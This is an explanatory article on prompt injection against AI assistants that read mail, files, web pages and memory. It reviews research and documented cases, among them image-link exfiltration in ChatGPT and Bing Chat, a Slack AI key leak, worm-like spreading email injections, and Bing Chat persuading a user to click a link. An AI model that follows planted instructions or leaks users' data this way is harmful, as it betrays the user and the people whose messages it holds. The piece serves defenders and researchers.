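# Prompt injection against AI assistants that draw on many data sources

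## What AI assistants read, and what prompt injection is

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model that answers requests and may also read a user's data or act for the user. A typical request is "Prepare me for tomorrow's meeting." To answer it well, the assistant has to look up the meeting in the calendar, find the participants' emails about it, open the files they shared, perhaps search the web for news about a client, and use what it has stored from earlier conversations with the user. Other people wrote most of that material. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone supplies text that the language model treats as an instruction, and that text can reach the assistant inside an email or a shared file.

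The first version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, worked only from its training and the conversation on the screen. A user who wanted help with a meeting had to paste in the agenda and the emails, and so had the chance to read everything the model was given. According to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, early systems were conversations between one user and one AI agent, while conversations in today's products may include content from many sources, including the internet.

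Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for its office software, already offers meeting preparation as a standard feature in the Outlook calendar. An older version of Microsoft's *Prepare for your meeting with Copilot* lists what goes into the summary: chats from Teams (Microsoft's messaging and meeting program), emails and documents related to the meeting, a recap of the previous meeting, "and more". Microsoft warns that the answer may be generic if the participants have no shared documents or earlier messages. Copilot summarises only what the user has permission to open, so two people going to the same meeting may see different summaries. This rule doesn't exclude emails from strangers, because the recipient has permission to open them regardless of who wrote them.

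The context is all the text a model receives when it produces its next output: the system instructions from the operator (the company or organisation that runs the assistant), the user's request, and whatever the assistant has fetched. A whole mailbox rarely fits into the context, so the assistant relies on retrieval, a step that searches a store of documents or messages and puts the best matches into the context. In *Prompt injection*, a running collection of his posts, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes this as quite a simple trick in which the software finds fragments relevant to the question, joins them to the question, and sends the result to the model as a single prompt.

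A connector is a link that lets an assistant read from, or write to, another service such as a mailbox or file store. OpenAI now calls its connectors plugins. According to OpenAI's *Plugins and skills*, they let ChatGPT find emails in Gmail and draft replies, check a Google calendar and create events, summarise conversations in the messaging service Slack, and create or update pages in Notion, a program for shared notes. A tool is an operation that the software offers to the model, such as a web search or a calendar lookup. The model calls a tool by writing a request in a set format; the software carries out the request and adds the result to the context. An agent is an assistant that chooses and carries out a series of such steps. ChatGPT does this on a small scale in one of OpenAI's examples, where it finds the relevant email, checks the calendar and then prepares a meeting.

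Memory, finally, is what an assistant keeps from one conversation for use in later ones. It can overlap with the other sources. OpenAI says on a help page that if a user has switched memory on, eligible information from a linked Gmail, Calendar or Drive account may help to personalise ChatGPT. An email could therefore, in principle, affect an answer months later.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

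On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted the first well-known examples, several exchanges with GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. The task was to translate an English text into French, but the text contained an instruction of its own, and GPT-3 followed that instruction instead of translating. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security exploit as well as an academic curiosity. He proposed the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on programs that build database commands by joining their own code to something a user typed, such as a username. The attacker types something that the database runs as code. Developers were building products on GPT-3 in a similar way, joining their own instructions to a user's words, and the model received both as a single text.

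A public demonstration followed within days. On 15 September a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post mentioning remote work. Users soon got it to disclose its instructions, and in one reply it promised to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

Willison popularised the term "prompt injection" but credits a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with coining it on 13 May 2022, four months before his own post (Willison, 2025). The security company Preamble had already found the weakness. According to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May and made the report public that September.

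All of these were direct prompt injections, in which the attacker is the user and puts the injected text in their own request. In indirect prompt injection, the text comes from material the assistant reads, such as an email or a web page. The user makes an ordinary request and may never see the text that changed the result. Greshake, Endres and colleagues described this form in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023). They wrote that people had until then assumed the attacker would be the one talking to the model. They argued that once a model works with retrieved material, processing an untrusted document becomes comparable to running a stranger's program.

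To test the idea, they built a chat application on OpenAI's models and gave it tools that few products then had: web search, a view of the page the user had open, a way to fetch pages by web address, email, an address book and a simple memory. It resembled the assistant that prepares someone for a meeting. All the content was fake, and the application could not reach real websites or accounts. They also tried their attacks on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and on GitHub Copilot, which completes code for programmers.

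In the mock application, one incoming email led the assistant to send the injected text to people in the address book, much as a computer worm spreads. In another demonstration, the assistant saved injected text in its memory. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read back the last conversation. The injection then took effect again, and the assistant started talking like a pirate, which the researchers had chosen as a harmless sign of success. In a third demonstration, Bing Chat read a web page that the team had prepared, got a name from a researcher posing as a journalist, and then pressed the researcher to follow a link. The team had given it a goal but no advice on persuasion, so the model came up with the small talk, the flattery and the offer of an exclusive invitation itself.

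Greshake and colleagues sorted the possible harms into six groups: theft of information, fraud, intrusion into systems, the spread of malware, manipulated answers, and disruption of the service. Their demonstrations show that such attacks were possible but give little evidence of how often they would work, since each was an individual session and the paper reports no success rates. The results with GitHub Copilot were weak. The injections depended heavily on the surrounding code and lost much of their effect inside larger programs.

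The same thing can happen with no attacker involved. Willison describes a system that answered questions from the documentation for one of his programs. When someone asked it for the meaning of life, it replied in the character of a gerbil. Many retrieval systems rank passages by similarity to the question, and such a search always returns something, even if the match is poor. In this case the closest match was a sample prompt in some old release notes, and the model acted on it. Willison classed this as an accidental indirect prompt injection.

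The meaning of "prompt injection" has shifted as the products have changed. In Willison's first post, the untrusted text was whatever the user typed. OpenAI now describes prompt injection as an attack in which a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model by placing malicious instructions in the conversation. That definition would cover only the indirect form, so it would exclude what people did when they teased the recruitment bot.

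### Jailbreaking

People often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, which is an attempt to get past a model's safety rules. The jailbreaker is normally the user, who wants an answer the model would otherwise refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is a victim, and the assistant follows someone else's instructions.

Willison tried to separate the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" in a post of March 2024, though he doubted that the habit of confusing them could still be corrected. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if the system joins trusted text, such as a developer's instructions, to untrusted text. The distinction mattered to him because the two carry different risks. In his view, a jailbreak usually leads to an embarrassing screenshot and, in the worst theoretical case, to a model helping its user commit a crime. The harm from a prompt injection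 depends on what the application can access. A translation program that starts talking like a pirate hurts nobody, but an assistant that can search a mailbox and send messages could hand private documents to a stranger.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. Some products put part of their safety rules in the system instructions, so a user who overrides those instructions carries out a prompt injection and a jailbreak at once. Jailbreaking techniques can also help an attacker get past defences against injection. Specialists haven't always agreed on the terms either. Greshake and colleagues counted users who get round content restrictions as carrying out prompt injection. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* recounts a discussion on X, involving Goodside, Willison and Greshake, that changed its writer's mind about how to distinguish the two.

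### What is exposed, and who stands to lose

Untrusted content is any material that someone other than the user or operator could have written or altered. Calling content untrusted is not a judgment of its sender. A colleague's email is untrusted because the assistant can't be sure that the colleague wrote all of it, or that the quoted text and attachments came from anyone reliable. For the meeting request, nearly every source contains untrusted content.

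| Source | What the assistant looks for | Who else can put text there |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Time, participants, agenda | Anyone who can send the user an invitation |
| Mail | Earlier discussion of the topic | Anyone who has the address |
| Shared files | Drafts, figures, notes | Everyone with editing rights, and the authors of anything they pasted in |
| Web | News about a client or a subject | Whoever runs the page or can post on it |
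| Memory | The user's preferences and past work | Usually nobody directly, though the assistant may save material it read elsewhere |

A system's attack surface is the full set of points where an attacker can influence it or take something out of it. Every row of the table adds a way in. The ways out matter as much, because an attacker who wants private data has to move it somewhere they can read it, which is called exfiltration. An assistant that can send mail or fetch web pages is able to do this. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate outside.

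Most email fraud depends on the victim mistakenly opening an attachment or following a link, but a zero-click attack does not. If a user asks an assistant for help with tomorrow's meeting, the assistant may search the mailbox for anything related to it and read an attacker's message that the user never opened.

The user has the most obvious things to lose: private messages and files, passwords, money, and accurate answers. A user who relies on a doctored summary in a negotiation may never find out why it went badly. Because an agent acts through the user's accounts, the user may also have to answer for messages and changes that an attacker caused.

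The operator faces different losses. If an employer runs the assistant, the files it can access include company secrets. If a technology company runs it for the public, the company loses its customers' trust when an attack succeeds. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that attackers could also target the service itself by giving it so much work that it slows down or fails.

The attacker risks little. Greshake and colleagues observed that prompt injection takes less technical skill and money than other attacks on machine-learning systems, and almost no knowledge of the model. An attacker can target one person, or the public through a web page. Criminals have begun to try it. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both the reader and the reader's AI assistant.

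Prompt injection can also expose people whose data the user holds. A mailbox may contain a client's contract terms, a colleague's reasons for taking sick leave, or a friend's new address. These people did not choose the assistant, and many will not know that it exists. The user's permissions still let the assistant read their messages, so an attacker may obtain things they wrote in confidence to one person. In the mock application that Greshake and colleagues built, the injected email also went next to the people in the address book.

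## Why models follow instructions found in data

### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When an assistant prepares a user for a meeting, its software turns the whole context, from the system instructions to the retrieved emails, into a single sequence of tokens. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one to the end and repeats. It produces both summaries and requests to send an email this way.

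The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) points out that, in the usual design, a token gets the same embedding whoever wrote it. The word "send" starts out as the same numbers in the operator's instructions and in a stranger's email. Pant and colleagues compared published system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in the prompts, depending on the model, also occurred in the messages.

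Next comes attention, the step that combines information from different positions in the sequence. For each position, the model scores the positions before it, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the weighted contributions. The standard score for position i looking at position j is

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the model computes from what it currently holds at the two positions. Nothing in this formula stands for the source of the text, as Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, observe. When the model is about to choose a tool, a stranger's email therefore contributes to the same sum as the operator's instructions. It has to contribute something, because an assistant that gave the email no weight could not summarise it.

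The sequence contains markers that show where the system instructions, the user's words and the tool results begin, and developers train models to rank these parts. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) sets out the order that OpenAI uses: system instructions from the model's provider, then instructions from the application's developer, then the user, then tool results. The rule is exact on paper. It starts with every possible response, lets each rank in turn narrow the set, and ignores any instruction that would leave the set empty. Taken literally, this would let an email add any instruction that doesn't contradict the ranks above it, so the higher ranks have to rule out such additions. But the model learns the rule from examples. Software can keep outsiders from inserting genuine markers, but nothing in the calculation forces the model to give the text behind a tool marker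 less authority.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well the markers that label text by source, such as user or tool, work. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, on four open models. They trained each probe on identical passages of web text behind different markers, so it could learn only the marker's effect on those numbers. The researchers then put users' messages from 200 real conversations behind the marker for tool results. The probes still gave the messages a 76% to 88% probability of being a user's words and at most a 20% probability of being a tool's, so the wording had more influence than the marker.

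In a further test, Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to get an agent to send out a private file. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts where the model's internal state represented the injected command least strongly as the user's, and in 70% where it did so most strongly. This is good evidence that confusion about the source is related to the failures. However, the probed models were small to medium-sized, and the leading commercial models may separate text from different sources more clearly.

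### Why the SQL fix does not carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older problem that has a reliable fix. When a website looks up customers by a name that a visitor types, the programmer can use a parameterised query, which gives the database a command with an empty slot for the name. The database fixes the structure of the command before it fills the slot, so it treats anything the visitor types as a name, and nobody has to recognise malicious input.

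On 8 December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, warns against taking the comparison with SQL injection too far. He argues that a database treats instructions and data as different things, whereas in a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". A developer therefore can't guarantee that the model will never act on the text in a given part of a prompt. Training a model to prefer genuine instructions, or highlighting which text is data, tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

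*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty of separating instructions from data to natural language. A database can fix the structure of an SQL command before any value arrives because SQL has a formal grammar. Ordinary English lacks one, and models learn in training to follow instructions wherever they appear.

The "worse" in David C's title also refers to history. Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many unprotected websites already relied on databases. Safer defaults spread only after a decade of break-ins. He fears the same pattern as companies build generative AI into most of their applications. He is a little optimistic in calling SQL injection rare in today's websites. In 2025 MITRE, which maintains a standard catalogue of software flaws,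 still ranked it the second most dangerous. A fix protects only the programs that use it, and prompt injection has no equivalent fix.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests comparing the assistant instead to a confused deputy, a program with legitimate rights that is misled into using them for someone who lacks them. The assistant preparing for a meeting fits this description. A stranger who emails the user cannot open the user's files, but the assistant can. If the email leads the assistant to fetch a file and send it out, every permission check passes, because the checks establish which account is making the request, and the request does come from the user's assistant.

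In ordinary software a developer can repair this, for example by making the program check the rights of whoever it is acting for. A similar check in an assistant would require tracing each action to the text that prompted it, which can't be done reliably when all the text is in a single sequence. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use, and to limit the damage the attacker could do. If an operator can't accept the remaining risk, he writes, a language model may be the wrong choice.

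### False data without an instruction

A deputy doesn't need a false order to go wrong. A false fact will do, and Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, built their study around that possibility. They divide the data in an agent's context into trusted data, which the tool itself generates, and untrusted data, which an outsider can write. In an email, the mail service supplies the sender's address and the sender writes the body. Call the instructions I, the trusted data T, the untrusted data U and the attacker's text A. In both of the attacks they compare, A arrives inside U. When an injected instruction succeeds, the model's output is roughly what it would have been with A among the instructions:

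Model(I, T, U + A) ≈ Model(I + A, T, U)

In agent data injection, the output is roughly what it would have been with A among the trusted data:

Model(I, T, U + A) ≈ Model(I, T + A, U)

The agent continues the user's task, using facts the attacker supplied. A user might tell a coding agent to apply only the fix that a project's maintainer recommends. The agent follows this instruction but mistakes a stranger's comment for the maintainer's.

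Choi and colleagues demonstrated such errors in real products. Three agents that operate web pages (Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser) could click the wrong button, including one that made a purchase. Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) could run a stranger's command or accept malicious code into a project. Asking the user for approval gave little protection because the explanation the user saw was based on the same false data. The team reported the flaws before submitting the paper, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged them.

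The researchers first tested six models from those three companies on their own, outside an agent, using 157 cases drawn from calendars, emails, code discussions, web pages and similar material. With no added defence, attacks succeeded 31% to 43% of the time on structured records and 33% to 100% of the time on web pages. The researchers then tested a complete agent running GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with mail, files, banking and travel bookings. They compared 108 false-data injections of their own with the benchmark's 935 existing instruction injections. The false-data injections succeeded in 49.1% of attempts, compared with 0.2% for the instruction injections.

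Those two figures show that a model can look almost immune on a standard test and still fail about half the time against a kind of attack the test leaves out. They don't show that false data is inherently hundreds of times more effective. The 935 instruction attacks came from a public benchmark, and developers have had time to train against attacks like them. The team wrote the 108 data attacks for this study and assumed an attacker who knew the format of the agent's data.

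Defences that look only for instructions did very little. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter that screens incoming text, flagged 326 of the 935 instruction attacks and none of the 108 data attacks. AlignmentCheck uses a second model to check whether an agent's actions still match the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 data attacks because the actions did match the request. It referred the other 14 to a person but identified the right cause in only one. Only the strictest defence tested, which tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts its use, stopped every data attack. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

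*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that even if a model never followed an outsider's instructions, hostile data could still corrupt the details an agent passes to its tools, such as an address or a file name.

### Confusion or failed alignment?

An agent may follow an injected instruction because it mistook the text for part of its task, or because the attacker got past some learned resistance to harmful requests. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tried to separate these explanations with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes.

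Rahman and Kim had an agent running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, summarise a web page while holding a made-up secret. Its instructions included a confidentiality policy that forbade it to reveal the secret to the user or send it anywhere except one trusted address. All the tools were dummies that only recorded what the agent tried to do. Some pages contained an open request for the secret, and others presented the same leak as a routine part of the work. The researchers tested both kinds of page with the policy in place and then without it.

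| Condition | Open requests that succeeded | Reworded requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| With the confidentiality policy | 0% | 31.9% (51 of 160) |
| Without it | 0% | 38.1% (61 of 160) |

Removing the policy had little effect. Rahman and Kim infer that the model followed the reworded instruction because it looked like a specification of the task, not because the model first refused and then gave way. On this reading, the failure is a confusion of data with instructions rather than "defeated alignment".

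The experiment does not fully support this inference. Rahman and Kim removed a passage from the system instructions, but nothing the model had learned in training. The zeros in the table show that GPT-4o ignored every open request even when no policy told it to, which suggests that training accounted for much of its resistance. If so, the reworded pages may have bypassed that trained resistance, and removing the policy could not reveal this. Rahman and Kim accept elsewhere in the paper that their results across six models are consistent with a bypassed refusal. Rewording made a large difference to the five models that resisted most of the open requests and almost none to Mistral 7B, which resisted least, though they treat that model as an anomaly rather than as confirmation.

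The policy had little effect partly because of its wording. With a broader policy that ruled out passing on the secret in any form, 0 of 120 reworded attacks succeeded. A version that listed particular behaviours without the general clause let through 39 of 80. So a policy can matter a great deal, but the one in the ablation was too narrow to cover the instructions in the pages.

The six-point difference in the ablation could also be due to chance. Two runs of the same configuration, both with the policy in place, differed by eight percentage points, with 51 and 64 successes in 160 trials each. Even if we treat the trials as independent, the ablation's counts are compatible with anything from a policy that slightly increased successes to one that cut them by about 17 points.

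The ablation supports only the conclusion that this policy was not what protected GPT-4o. It doesn't show whether the model misread the source of the text or lost a learned caution, and both could happen in the same attack. Ye and colleagues' probes are better evidence for confusion about the source, because they measure how the model represents the text before it acts. Comparing one model's responses to Rahman and Kim's pages before and after its safety training would directly test the explanation that it lost a learned caution.

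### Whether the weakness is permanent

One argument that training can remove this weakness is that models already resist many attacks. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini against a second model that kept generating new conflicts between instructions of different rank, and its resistance to human testers rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. If better training keeps raising such figures, the weakness might shrink until few people worry about it. Ye and colleagues doubt that such training addresses the cause. They think models have mostly memorised what attacks look like and have not learned to recognise where text comes from, so each new form of attack needs its own round of training.

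Pant and colleagues argue that training can never provide a guarantee in today's design. Their proof begins with an ideal observer who sees only the model's internal numbers and has to guess whether they came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely, the observer's smallest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of numbers and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. Any overlap leaves some error. Attention carries untrusted text into the calculation that chooses actions, and an attacker can express the same content in endlessly many ways, while training covers a finite number of them. Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside the shared calculation can guarantee that a harmless change of form will never change what the model does.

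The lack of a guarantee does not mean that a model is bound to fail, since it may respond correctly to a wording it never met in training. The overlap is also certain only for single tokens, which look the same from any source. The proof assumes that there is still an overlap once the model has taken the surrounding text into account. Pant and colleagues support this assumption with measurements on one model, but they compared system prompts with user messages, which differ in subject and style as well as in source. In their small trial, two models refused the harmful requests in all five attacks. The argument is a sound reason not to rely on training alone for anything important, but it gives little indication of how often a well-trained model will fail.

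The proof exempts designs that enforce a separation between instructions and data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) applies a fixed rotation to the embedding of every token that the software labels as data, so "send" in an email and "send" in an instruction have different embeddings from the start. With ordinary training and no specific training against attacks, average attack success rates fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections and from 45% to 36% on a harder one. The rotation gives the model better information about which tokens are data, but the model still has to learn how to use that information.

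Zhang and colleagues went further and changed attention. The software labels each token as the operator's, the model's own, the user's (or other trusted material), or untrusted, and the score becomes

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + B

where B depends on the two labels. B is strongly negative when the model's own output or the user's text would draw on untrusted text. On three sets of attacks unlike those in training, success rates were at most 0.03% for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the researchers switched B off, the rates rose to between 12% and 98%, so the added term was doing the work.

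Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model suppresses legitimate material labeled untrusted as thoroughly as it suppresses an attack. This is a serious drawback for an assistant that has to read other people's documents. In their training examples and the matching test set, the surrounding document was labeled trusted and only the inserted attack was labeled untrusted. A real assistant doesn't know which sentence of an email an attacker wrote, so it would have to label the whole email untrusted and could then make little use of it. They tested usefulness with 805 general requests, which don't measure this loss. Other designs put the separation outside the model, in the software that decides which actions to allow.

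*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that attackers would still succeed against a model that never mistook data for an instruction. Its example is an email that asks for a travel refund and claims that the head of department has approved it. The claim is data, and the agent is supposed to take approvals into account. An agent that ignores all such claims will block genuine refunds, but one that accepts them can be cheated. To test existing filters, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, which asserted an authority in only one of the two. Two versions of Prompt Guard could barely tell them apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. This is unsurprising, because the filters were built to find injected instructions.

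Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian call their impossibility argument informal, and it assumes the agent has no evidence beyond what it has read. Clerks who process invoices face the same difficulty and deal with it by checking. An agent that can look up the approval in the company's own records, or ask the head of department, doesn't have to decide from the email alone.

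## The earlier risk: leaks from a single conversation or workspace

In early 2023, a typical chatbot's context held only the operator's system instructions, the current conversation, and sometimes a web page that the user had pasted in or the assistant had fetched.

In February 2023, one day after Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu got it to print its system instructions, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). The instructions included the chatbot's codename, Sydney, and an order not to disclose it. Another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same text by a different method, and Microsoft confirmed that it was genuine. Liu's original prompt stopped working within days, but he soon found another that worked.

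This was a direct injection, so no other user lost anything, but it revealed some of how Microsoft steered its product. OWASP, a nonprofit organisation for software security, advises in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that the system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and that developers should keep passwords and other credentials out of it. If an operator does that, a leak of this kind is mostly an embarrassment.

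The conversation and the page can contain the user's own secrets, such as unpublished code, a draft contract or a question about an illness. An attacker who has planted text on a web page can't see the user's screen, but in spring 2023 researchers showed that displaying an answer in the ordinary way could send the screen's contents to the attacker.

### How an image or a link carries data out

Many web addresses end with extra values, such as the words someone typed into a search box. A browser sends these values to the server with the rest of the address, and servers commonly log the requests they receive. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that if an attacker gets a model to load an address containing private information, the attacker can read that information in their own server's log.

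Chatbots usually format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. The model writes a short piece of text that includes an address, and the chat page turns it into a working link or a visible picture. An attack through an image has four steps:

1. The assistant reads a text that the attacker wrote.
2. The model follows it and includes an image in its answer. The image's address names the attacker's server and contains something from the conversation or the page.
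3. The chat page displays the answer, and the user's browser requests the image from that server.
4. The server records the address, including the data.

The model only writes text here. The browser or app makes the connection, so a developer can stop the leak without making the model better at resisting injections.

A link sends nothing until someone clicks it, unlike an image, which a browser loads automatically. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to offer their pretend journalist a link whose address contained a scrambled form of the name he had given. The link would have sent the name only if he clicked it. They also recognized that an assistant with web access could make the request itself, since a search or a page fetch sends information out as well as bringing it in.

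*New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, by the software engineer Roman Samoilenko, describes an attack that used images to leak users' messages from the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. A web page added the injected text to whatever a visitor copied, and the visitor pasted the result into ChatGPT without looking closely. ChatGPT's answers then included a transparent one-pixel image whose address contained the user's messages. This could continue for the rest of the chat.

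Samoilenko says the attack was unreliable but gives no success rate. The same injection sometimes worked and sometimes didn't, because ChatGPT's output varies and depends on the earlier conversation. He found it easy to take the user's previous message or a piece of code, but very difficult to get passwords or access keys. When ChatGPT was slow, a user might also notice the strange address as it appeared.

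### Bing Chat, 2023

The security researcher Johann Rehberger found the same weakness in Bing Chat that spring. Bing Chat could run in a sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser and read the page the user had open. Part of such a page may come from someone other than its owner, such as a commenter or an advertiser.

*Bing Chat*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes his demonstration. A user opened a page containing his text and began to chat about it. The injection took effect immediately, but the image appeared only a couple of exchanges later, a delay Rehberger had built in to show how much control an attacker had over the conversation. The image's address carried data from the page to his server without the user clicking on anything. The data included a secret he had placed further down the page.

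An attacker could reach the open page and the chat. If the page was a news article, that gave the attacker almost nothing. The danger was in pages that combine private details with other people's text, such as an internal document with comments. In his post, Rehberger reports demonstrating the method on a page he had prepared, but he gives no success rate or evidence that criminals had used it.

He reported the flaw to Microsoft on 8 April 2023, and on 15 June Microsoft told him that it had put a fix in place. He could see that Bing Chat's content security policy, the list of places from which a browser may load a site's material, now allowed images from only four of Microsoft's own addresses. His earlier tests stopped working, though he couldn't tell whether Microsoft had changed anything else. Such a policy blocks the image request but not the injection, so a hostile page could still alter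 an answer or add a link that the user might follow.

OpenAI was slower to fix the problem. Rehberger reported it in ChatGPT on 9 April 2023, and the company first decided on "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*. The same post says that Microsoft, Anthropic and Zapier, a company that connects online services, fixed the problem in their own products. In December 2023, ChatGPT's web version began checking an image's address before loading it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes this as a welcome but partial fix, because small amounts of data could still get out and the iPhone app didn't yet have the check.

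OpenAI published the reasoning behind its current safeguard in January 2026. It argues that a list of trustworthy sites would give incomplete protection and produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. ChatGPT therefore checks whether OpenAI's own web crawler, which has no access to anyone's conversations, has already found the exact address in public. If it has, the address is unlikely to contain a user's secrets, and the assistant may load it. Otherwise the assistant has to look for another source or show the user a warning. OpenAI claims only that the check protects against quiet leaks through the address itself. The check doesn't make a page's content trustworthy or prevent the page from misleading the user.

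Rehberger called this a significant improvement, but "not a solved problem", in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. One of his worries was that a good check helps only if every team building part of the product remembers to use it. He counts dozens of similar flaws in AI products since his first report. By late November 2025, Willison, who calls the image version "Markdown exfiltration", had collected 41 posts on his blog about exfiltration attacks. The remedy for images had been public since 2023, but developers often repeat the flaw by building new products without it.

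### Slack AI, August 2024

In Rehberger's demonstration, the attacker's text and the secret were on the same page. They didn't have to be together in an attack on Slack AI, which answers questions by searching the messages in a workspace (one organisation's area of Slack). For each user, it searched the private channels they belonged to and all the workspace's public channels, including those they had never joined.

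Anyone with an account in the workspace could therefore put text where Slack AI might find it. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, by PromptArmor, a company that tests the security of AI products, describes an attacker who creates a public channel with no other members and posts one message in it. Colleagues would see the channel only if they searched for it.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user had stored an API key, a credential that lets a program use an online service, in a private channel that nobody else could open. When the user asked Slack AI for the key, retrieval put both the user's note and the attacker's message into the context. The answer contained a misleading link with the key in its address, and if the user clicked it, the key went to the attacker's server. The attacker never had access to the private channel and didn't need to know what was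 in it. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, stressed that the key was only an example and that the same method could expose all kinds of private details.

The user would have had trouble finding out what happened. Slack AI is supposed to cite every message that contributed to an answer, but here it cited only the user's own private channel. The attacker's message wasn't on the first page of search results either. In a second demonstration, Slack AI showed a phishing link to someone who had asked for a summary of their manager's messages. It did cite the attacker's channel that time, but users can't rely on a warning that appears only sometimes.

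PromptArmor reported the flaw to Slack on 14 August 2024 and answered two rounds of questions. On 19 August, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It said the information in PromptArmor's first video had been in a public channel, which every member of a workspace is meant to be able to search. This didn't address the attacker's ability to post in a public channel, which the attack depended on. According to PromptArmor, the stolen key was in a private channel. Willison took the reply as a sign that Slack didn't yet understand the problem.

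PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. In its announcement, Slack (2024) said the attack was possible only "under very limited and specific circumstances" and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. It told the press it would notify any affected customers it found, according to ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*. Slack did not explain in either statement what the patch changed.

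The circumstances were indeed narrow. The attacker needed an account in the same workspace, and the victim had to ask about the right subject and then click, so the attack suited a dishonest colleague better than a stranger.

But on the day PromptArmor sent its report, Slack AI also began to draw on uploaded files and documents from Google Drive. An employee might download a document with hidden text and upload it to Slack in good faith, and the attacker would then need no account. PromptArmor thought this attack highly likely to work but had finished its tests before the change. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that Slack did not answer a reporter's question about the risk from files. Administrators could prevent Slack AI from using files.

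### The same route in 2026

Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, tested whether an attacker who controls only a web page can get private information out of ChatGPT. In their scenario, the victim finds the attacker's blog through a search engine and asks ChatGPT to summarise it. The page looks harmless in the browser but contains text that only the assistant will notice. The private information is in ChatGPT's memory, which the researchers assume is sent with every request.

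They ran two experiments, on different versions of ChatGPT.

| | Injection test | Leak test |
|---|---|---|
| Version | ChatGPT 5.3 | ChatGPT 5.2 |
| What the researchers looked for | Whether the model carried out the page's instruction | Whether private data reached the researchers' server |
| Result | New technique: 121 of 168 attempts (72%); older technique: 4 of 136 (3%) | An invented birthday appeared in the server's log |
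| Success rate for a leak | Not measured | Not reported |

In the leak test, ChatGPT's own web tool made the request, so the victim didn't have to click anything in the answer. The attack also needed a jailbreaking step, because the model often refuses to put personal information into a web address. The server logged three requests from ChatGPT within five seconds, and the last one contained the birthday.

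The 72% measures only the injection, on a different version from the one that leaked data. Stealing data would also require the jailbreak and the web request to succeed, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the jailbreak's success rate affects the whole chain. The comparison with the older technique is also less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI had been able to train against that technique since 2022.

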